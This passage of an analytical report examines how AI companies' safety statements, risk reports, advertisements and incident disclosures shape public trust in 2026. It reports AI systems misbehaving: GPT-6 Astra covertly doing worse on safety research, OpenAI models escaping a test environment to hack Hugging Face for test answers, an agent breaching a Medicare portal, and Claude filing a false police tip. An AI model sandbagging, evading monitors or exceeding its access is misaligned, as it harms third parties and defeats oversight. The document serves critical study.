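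In its summary of the survey, Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative answer, a small example of treating missing evidence as good news. In many larger claims, the company likewise concludes that there was no problem because nobody reported one.

A lack of reported problems is some evidence of safety if someone would probably have noticed a problem. METR counted the absence of public reports that Anthropic's model had automated research in any key field as evidence, alongside its test results. But safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. According to a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that summer an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, or automated filters, for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. If the company had written halfway through those months that its filters had flagged nothing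 unusual, the statement could have been accurate while providing almost no evidence of safety.

Describing a process as if it were a result is probably the easiest of the four to do innocently, because the people who did the work know how hard it was. For example, OpenAI's page about GPT-4, which De and colleagues quote and which was still on the company's website in 2025, says that the company "spent more than 6 months working across the organization" to make the model safer before release. Six months is how long the staff worked, but readers need to know how much safer the model became. A long effort could even mean that the model was unusually hard to make safe. A result would be, for example, how often the model helped with dangerous requests before and after the work.

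Comparisons with other industries can have a similar effect. Anthropic justified its evaluations by comparing them to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. Those checks reassure people largely because outside authorities can ground an aircraft or close a power station that fails.

Omissions are the hardest flaw for outsiders to detect. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This is one critic's judgement of how much emphasis the danger deserved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises the company's August risk report for revealing alarming things that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but that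 praise depends on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it", which ordinary readers cannot check.

Companies can also state limits well. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Readers can tell that this conclusion covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and leaves out other dangers, such as criminals using the models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued the conclusion would also hold for some future models. The main weakness is that readers could take "very low" to mean anything from one in a thousand to one in a million.

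### How much faster was Anthropic's research?

In one case, an outside assessor could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing on how much AI had sped up the company's own research. The pace matters because people have less time to find problems with one model if the next arrives sooner.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), set a threshold for what the company calls dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or some other input. The most important thing for a reader to learn was therefore whether the speed-up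 was above or below a factor of two.

Anthropic disclosed in a 186-page risk report, published on 14 August, that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems. Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

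METR had access to a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

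The public sentence was true on Anthropic's best estimate, but it was too reassuring. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might easily imagine a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed 2. Adding "though it is close, and we may be wrong" would have fixed most of the problem. Secrecy doesn't seem to be a good excuse for leaving that out, since Anthropic allowed METR to publish the gist three months later.

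In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

The same day, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

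The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores had risen before and since October 2025.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
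| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The benchmarks alone can't show whether the factor is above or below two. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If that is right and the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.7 times that level. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, nonetheless concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

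METR's overall judgement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied heavily on evidence that readers can't see. The evaluators say they could share their broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and arguably about safety too, since helping rivals go faster would worsen the problem METR was investigating, but a company that wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same explanation.

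METR was allowed to disclose that material was redacted and where this mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. It warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises Anthropic for permitting the study but calls on Congress to demand the full version.

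Anthropic disputed little of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was hard to determine. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information.

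Meanwhile, Anthropic was changing its wording for investors. At the start of November it amended its S-1, and the new version had more text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a passage Cotra quotes, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic amended the filing again and said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

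The policy allows for this, because expecting the acceleration is enough to reach the threshold. The wording also lets Anthropic accept that it has reached the threshold without conceding that it had already reached it in August. That distinction may be honest, since METR measured the pace in October, when Anthropic had newer models, and its estimate of about two does not prove that the August figure was wrong. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic knew in August how uncertain the figure was and left this out of the public version.

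The dispute is only about the pace of progress. Nobody showed that the acceleration had harmed anyone, and METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from the July models was low. A headline such as "AI company hid danger" would therefore overstate the danger.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave a calmer account in October 2026, reporting no significant speed-up from AI in its own research even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

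In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements could both be true. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind. A company can also release models more often without their capabilities rising faster overall, if each release is a smaller improvement. And AI could contribute a lot to research that is not speeding up. As Cotra explains, researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more work. If AI now supplies that extra work, it would be a major factor in every gain while the pace of progress stayed the same.

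Argon's unusually good score is harder to reconcile, because the October report explained it without crediting AI. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" included that model, either the explanation changed or one of the accounts was incomplete.

The settings probably also affected the emphasis. "No significant speed-up" is reassuring in a report about risk, while AI that helps to build better AI is appealing in an interview about new products. People who saw only one of the statements would get very different ideas of how fast AI is progressing, depending on which one they saw. DeepMind could have avoided this by saying which models Kavukcuoglu meant and whether the October index had since risen above its trend.

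### A failure that OpenAI could not explain

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it was doing so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The poor work was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the tasks, some of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right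 to refuse many of these tasks openly, so the problem was that it appeared to be trying when it wasn't.

OpenAI mostly missed this in its monitoring. The company found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but did not find the exact cause.

This OpenAI report avoids most of the faults described above. It gives a result with a comparison and includes the two facts most likely to worry readers, that the monitoring failed and that the cause is unknown. Such a serious admission should make OpenAI's next reassurance somewhat more believable, though nobody outside the company knows how many similar findings it has not disclosed.

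The finding also weakens other safety documents, because AI now does some of the research they rely on. If a model can do poor safety work without anyone noticing, a company could report in good faith that its researchers looked for a flaw and found none, even though the AI they used had searched only superficially.

### What employees told Axios

A company's latest published safety document may describe older models than the ones its staff are now working on. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

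These people told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One cause they described was that models trained by reinforcement learning get better at cheating to earn their rewards, which can include getting around safeguards. The other was that the most advanced models reveal less of their reasoning or give whoever is monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some employees thought researchers could solve this. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

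This evidence is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous, "many" is imprecise, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people could be a small minority of the staff. But some of them have seen tests that the public hasn't, and the claim about monitoring is consistent with what OpenAI had published three weeks earlier.

The doubts don't directly contradict Anthropic's August report either, because that report rated the risk from its July models as low, and the employees were talking about models that existed in November. But a member of the public who looked up Anthropic's risk rating that week could have found "low" and reasonably assumed it applied to whatever the company was working on.

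An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The requirements may not end up slowing releases, and adopting them doesn't show whether anyone can control the models, which was the employees' concern.

Anthropic's spokesperson was more forthcoming, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the hardest safety work was still ahead, that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The statement about internal models goes against Anthropic's interests because it rules out the easy answer that an unreleased model can't hurt anyone. But in the replies Mills quoted, neither company addressed how often its models had escaped control in tests, which would help readers judge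 whether the employees were right.

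## Warnings, advertising and incident disclosures by AI companies

Most people will never read a risk report. They are more likely to hear an AI executive on the news, see an advertisement, or learn that a company's model has broken into someone else's computers.

### Do executives' warnings cause distrust?

In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* described a growing complaint about the heads of AI companies. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said on a podcast that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that AI could wipe out many white-collar jobs and said he could not rule out that Claude was conscious. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, had predicted that AI would cost highly educated voters economic and political power. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% viewed AI positively.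 Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028.

Axios offers two explanations for why AI executives promote their technology by warning about it. The warnings may appeal to investors, because they suggest that perhaps only a few companies can build something so powerful and dangerous safely. The executives may also believe what they say. Both explanations could be true of the same person, and neither establishes whether the warnings are accurate.

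Amodei rejected the complaint in August, in a post that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduces. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but said the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that began decades ago. In his view, ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of finding new ways to cheat them, and AI is the latest case. He thought a cheerful marketing campaign would fail because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Amodei is not a neutral judge of whether his own warnings did damage.

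Experiments support part of Sacks's complaint. Palm and colleagues found that an article about AI's risks made people less favourable to AI, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. But neither experiment tested a warning from a company that sells AI. Candour can also raise trust even as it puts people off a product, as it did in Petersen and colleagues' vaccine experiments.

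The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 suggests that worry and distrust do not always go together:

| How much people say they know about AI | Very concerned about AI | Hardly ever trust information from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 25% |
| A good amount | 39% | 20% |
| Just some | 35% | 25% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 44% |

People who know a lot about AI have presumably heard the most warnings from its executives. They were the most worried, but the people who knew least were the most distrustful. This is only a hint of how warnings affect trust in AI companies, because the trust question was about AI's answers, and only about 200 people said they knew a great deal about AI. People who distrust AI may also avoid learning about it.

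The same poll poses problems for both sides of the dispute. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while trust in the information AI gives hardly changed. Whatever was worrying people did not make them doubt chatbots' answers more. But decades-old distrust can't explain such a quick rise. At most, it explains why AI companies started with a poor reputation.

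The timing of changes in public opinion doesn't match executives' warnings especially well. Gallup found that attitudes to AI improved between 2023 and 2025, when executives were already talking about extinction. Semafor connects the reversal in 2026 with AI's spread into businesses and classrooms. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Amodei's predictions about white-collar jobs may have contributed to that rise, but so may people's difficulty finding work. The warnings probably add to people's fear, but there is little evidence that they are its main cause.

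Amodei's remedy has some support. In March, Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI would do more harm or good in health care (45% to 43%), but in education far more expected harm than good (64% to 27%). They seem more willing to accept AI where they can imagine it helping them. Still, a cure for cancer would mainly demonstrate ability, and people also judge companies on integrity. Drug companies already make medicines that work, yet people in the acne experiment judged a drug company more harshly than a local doctor. People might welcome an AI company's cures and still doubt what it says about safety.

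Executives might make AI more popular if they stopped warning the public about its risks. But if they still believed the warnings, their silence would leave people more confident than the evidence justifies.

### The airline comparison

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that talking about safety is a problem because it reminds people of danger. In her view, Amodei's habit of associating Anthropic with safety implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe, Anthropic included. This may impress engineers, investors and corporate customers, who take it as a sign of diligence, but she thinks it alarms everyone else.

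Her evidence comes from airlines. According to the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s they had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, which might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this habit in the 1980s, running a campaign that insisted it was safe amid threats of hijackings and bombings on transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn said the disaster finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

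Pan Am is a poor comparison for Amodei, because it told passengers they were safe and he tells people they may not be. Pan Am's campaign looks more like the British government's statements about beef. The case may suggest that AI companies should not promise a level of safety that somebody else can destroy.

Gioino's history also covers what airlines said in advertisements, but it has no data on what passengers thought. Over the same decades, flying became far safer and official investigators published the causes of crashes, so nobody can tell from the history of advertising how much the airlines' silence reassured passengers. It seems unlikely to have been the main factor. Passengers could see for themselves that planes nearly always landed safely, and carefully chosen photographs would not have reassured them for long if crashes had remained common.

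Gioino notes that airlines moved safety out of their advertising and into compulsory briefings. Before every flight, cabin crew tell passengers how to escape from the plane, and people keep flying. An AI company could likewise leave safety out of its commercials and describe the risks fully in its safety documents. It would have less excuse than an airline for staying silent everywhere, because it may be the only party that knows its model did something dangerous, whereas an airline cannot hide a crash.

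### Anthropic's "hard questions" advertisement

In summer 2026, Anthropic did roughly the opposite of what the airlines did. Its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" opens on a burning house. In Gioino's description, the shots that follow include facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street, and rows of tombstones. Over these images, voices ask questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" According to the Free Press Journal, the film ends more positively.

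TechRadar reports that the voices belong to real people whom Anthropic interviewed. Anthropic's campaign website, *There's hope in hard questions*, is gentler than the film. On it, a substitute teacher who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker. Anthropic says the project is a way to understand the public's hopes and concerns, and that it must understand them to act in the public interest.

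Many viewers on social media found the film unsettling and bleak. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, wrote "i thought this was satire", but his opinion is weak evidence of how the general audience reacted. TechRadar called the reactions mixed. Fast Company Middle East attributed the backlash to existing attitudes rather than the film itself, arguing that people who already dislike AI may find anything Anthropic makes pandering or trivial. That would match the studies in which people interpreted new messages to fit their existing views on nuclear power or food additives.

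Social media comments cannot show whether the advertisement worked, since people who feel strongly are the most likely to post. Testing companies can get better evidence by showing an advertisement to a chosen sample. iSpot did this with "Problems", a 30-second spot from Anthropic's first big campaign in 2025, and found that Americans aged 16 to 49 responded mainly to how it looked. No similar results seem to be public for the 2026 film. Even if they were, knowing that viewers liked the visuals would not show whether they understood AI's risks more accurately.

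The film could give viewers a better opinion of Anthropic than they have grounds for, even though it never claims that AI is safe. In Prissé and colleagues' experiment, people trusted companies that gave full explanations, although they read none of the explanations. A company that asks whether AI can be trusted may similarly seem honest, although asking is easy and the film gives viewers no way to find out the answer. The website also says that Anthropic does its work "in the open". People can check that claim, and the record is mixed, since Anthropic let METR study its research and then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

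### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The summer's incidents gave people something more concrete to judge than warnings or advertisements. The first to become public involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but around 10 July they got out of the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. They eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers.

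Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion, then announced on 16 July that an AI agent was behind it, without knowing whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged how serious the break-in was, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Other wording was more favorable to OpenAI. The headline said the two companies were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", without mentioning that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident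 publicly. The next paragraph did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion itself. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". Many readers would have taken this to mean that its next model, Astra, had not been involved in any similar incident. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a model from the same family as Astra had given itself administrator access in a separate test on 19 July. This happened inside OpenAI's own network, so the July statement was accurate but too narrow to cover it. OpenAI may not have known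 about the other test when it published the update.

In the same update, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious "based on our review to date". One of its agents had already broken into an Australian government website in June, a breach OpenAI did not record until August. That breach was probably less severe, so it doesn't contradict the statement, but a flat assurance that nothing else had happened would have been false.

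OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, and it was more damaging than the July account. In late May, an internal team had seen agents go online without permission and leave messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" and called the incident a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, published their own investigation the same day.

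Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

The disclosure may also have led other companies to look harder for similar incidents. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that it had found three such incidents. Meta disclosed one of its own in the following weeks.

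### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one government health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

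OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

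The email said that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, and had used this to read some internal files and create a small test file. This is accurate but sounds much like a researcher reporting a flaw. A subject line such as "our AI agent broke into your website" might have prompted a more urgent response.

OpenAI also wrote that it had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patients' records or other personal information. This is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's records would have shown such access. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, revealed the breach around 23 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". This careful wording would have let him report bad news later without retracting anything.

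Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese openly criticized OpenAI over the hack of Medicare. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that he described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman he was disappointed that it had been disclosed late. Agents may also have compromised three other government systems. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, much of the officials' anger was about the delay.

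The government did not hurry to tell the public either. Albanese made his announcement about two weeks after OpenAI's email, and in the released messages, staff worried that OpenAI might go public before the government was ready. Some of the delay was justified, because it was spent confirming and fixing the flaw.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website recorded the tip as spam and that it never reached the police.

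CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this kind of model behaviour on several organisations' websites. The company wrote that the cases identified so far "had minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

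The police took a different tone in their statement, which said, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," and called on technology companies to stop their systems from submitting false information. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

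"Minimal" seems a fair description of the outcome in Philadelphia, since no detective spent time on the tip, but that outcome was partly luck. If the police had received the tip and believed it, they might have questioned an innocent person or raised a family's hopes. To judge how safe Claude is, readers need to know how often it does this sort of thing and what usually stops it. In this case, the tip was apparently stopped by the police website's spam handling, which Anthropic did not control.

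Outsiders also cannot check whether the word fits the other cases, because Anthropic left out the organisations' names. It had good reasons to do so, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A more informative sentence about Philadelphia would have been: "The tip did no harm that we know of, because the website treated it as spam."

### How quickly the companies told people

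| 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company responsible | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Event | From about 10 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company noticed | 19 July | By 12 August | Between 18 July and 7 October |
| Company told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September | 7 October |
| Public learned of the company's role | 21 July | About 23 September | 9 October |
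| Time from event to telling the victim | About 11 days | 83 days | 81 days |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident faster than the others, but it had little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, so investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI. Even a secretive company would probably have disclosed its role in that position, so the disclosure is weak evidence of honesty.

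The later Medicare and Philadelphia disclosures are better evidence because neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police had noticed anything, and the public might never have found out if the companies had kept quiet. By the logic of the Bayes calculation in the first section, these disclosures should do more for the companies' credibility than the one about Hugging Face. Public reaction seems to have been the opposite, at least in Australia, where officials focused on how long OpenAI had taken to disclose the incident.

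The officials had a point about the delay, though OpenAI can still get credit for admitting the incident. The flaw in the Medicare website remained open for the 83 days, and a criminal could have found it too. OpenAI could reasonably say that searching billions of runs takes time, but that doesn't explain the four weeks between recording the incident and sending the email.

People who hear about one incident after another may conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous, when part of the reason for the reports is that companies are looking harder. Knowing when each incident happened helps to distinguish the two explanations. The Medicare breach, for example, became news in September but happened before the Hugging Face break-in.

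### Opinion before and after the summer

The incidents might have changed public opinion a great deal. Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the summer, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

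The Quinnipiac University Poll describes the September result as little changed. Nearly all of the movement came before March, before any of the three incidents had happened. This is some evidence against a collapse in opinion over the summer, but not against a smaller effect. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3.

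Even a precise comparison would not isolate the effect of the incidents, because no comparable group of Americans lived through the six months from March to September without them. Many other things happened in that period, including Amodei's argument with his critics, Anthropic's advertisement and its own hacking disclosures. New and more useful products could have pleased people while the hacking worried them, leaving the total unchanged.

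Many people may also have been unaware of these incidents. Most participants in Engagious's August groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The Medicare news came out only about a week before Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September, and the Philadelphia tip became public in October. So the September poll is a test of public reaction to the Hugging Face break-in and to other companies' disclosures that summer.

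The question is also poorly suited to measuring reactions to the events, because someone could be horrified that a model hacked another company and still expect AI to be useful at home. Quinnipiac's September poll included more relevant questions. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and it also asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies. The March release covered neither topic, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

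Separating the effect of an incident from the effect of disclosing it is even harder, because the public normally learns of both at once. The Hugging Face break-in came closest to an exception, because for five days in July people could read that an AI agent was responsible without knowing that it was OpenAI's. That period was too short to measure with national polls, and few people would have followed the story that closely.

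A company deciding whether to disclose an incident cannot undo it, so the relevant comparison is between how much people would trust the company after an admission and how much they would trust it if they found out some other way. In White and Eiser's experiments, trust fell much further when managers hid a danger they had missed than when they admitted it, which suggests that people would not trust the company less after an admission. The experiments leave out the possibility that nobody ever finds out, which would tempt a company to keep a false tip in a spam folder to itself.

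## How regulation and outside oversight affect trust

Oversight could build trust because a law with a reporting deadline makes it riskier for a company to keep quiet about an incident, and an outside assessor may learn of the incident anyway. Plenty of research shows that people want rules, but much less covers whether they expect rules to increase their trust in AI, and almost none covers whether their trust increases once the rules exist. People can want rules without expecting to trust AI more because of them, and they can expect to trust it more and then not do so.

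### Support for regulation

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% disagreed. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

In the survey that Anthropic published in June, 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. However, "involved" can mean very little, and a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two of the eight areas the survey listed, privacy and child safety.

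Anthropic also asked people to choose the three actions that would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Holding companies legally liable for harm came first, with 47%, while 29% chose "independent watchdogs with real power". This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 86%, because people can approve of independent standards but give higher priority to other actions, such as legal liability.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 to find out what kind of AI rules they prefer. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented options whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals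 aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. Where the aims differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were only about a quarter as large. Respondents rated even the less popular features favourably on average, so most people seem to prefer almost any regulation to none.

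The results varied by country. In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Americans favoured government rules over company rules, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

The alternatives that respondents choose between strongly affect the results of this kind of research. Stanford HAI cites a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI than to protect industries through regulation. This result isn't directly comparable with Lundgren and Tallberg's, which appears to point the other way, because they gave respondents the option of protecting people rather than industries.

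### Fear of AI and trust in those who regulate it

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine who supports strong restrictions on AI. Average support for both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans, was a little above the middle of a seven-point scale.

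The best predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans was how dangerous people thought AI was. Among otherwise similar people, those one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Trust was a weaker predictor. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing development (−0.14), while people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both slowing (0.16) and bans (0.12).

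In the raw data, people who said they trusted governments were less likely to support slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies see less need for restrictions. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and in AI, the relationship reversed, and those who trusted government more were more likely to support restrictions. These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that changing anyone's trust would change their views on regulation.

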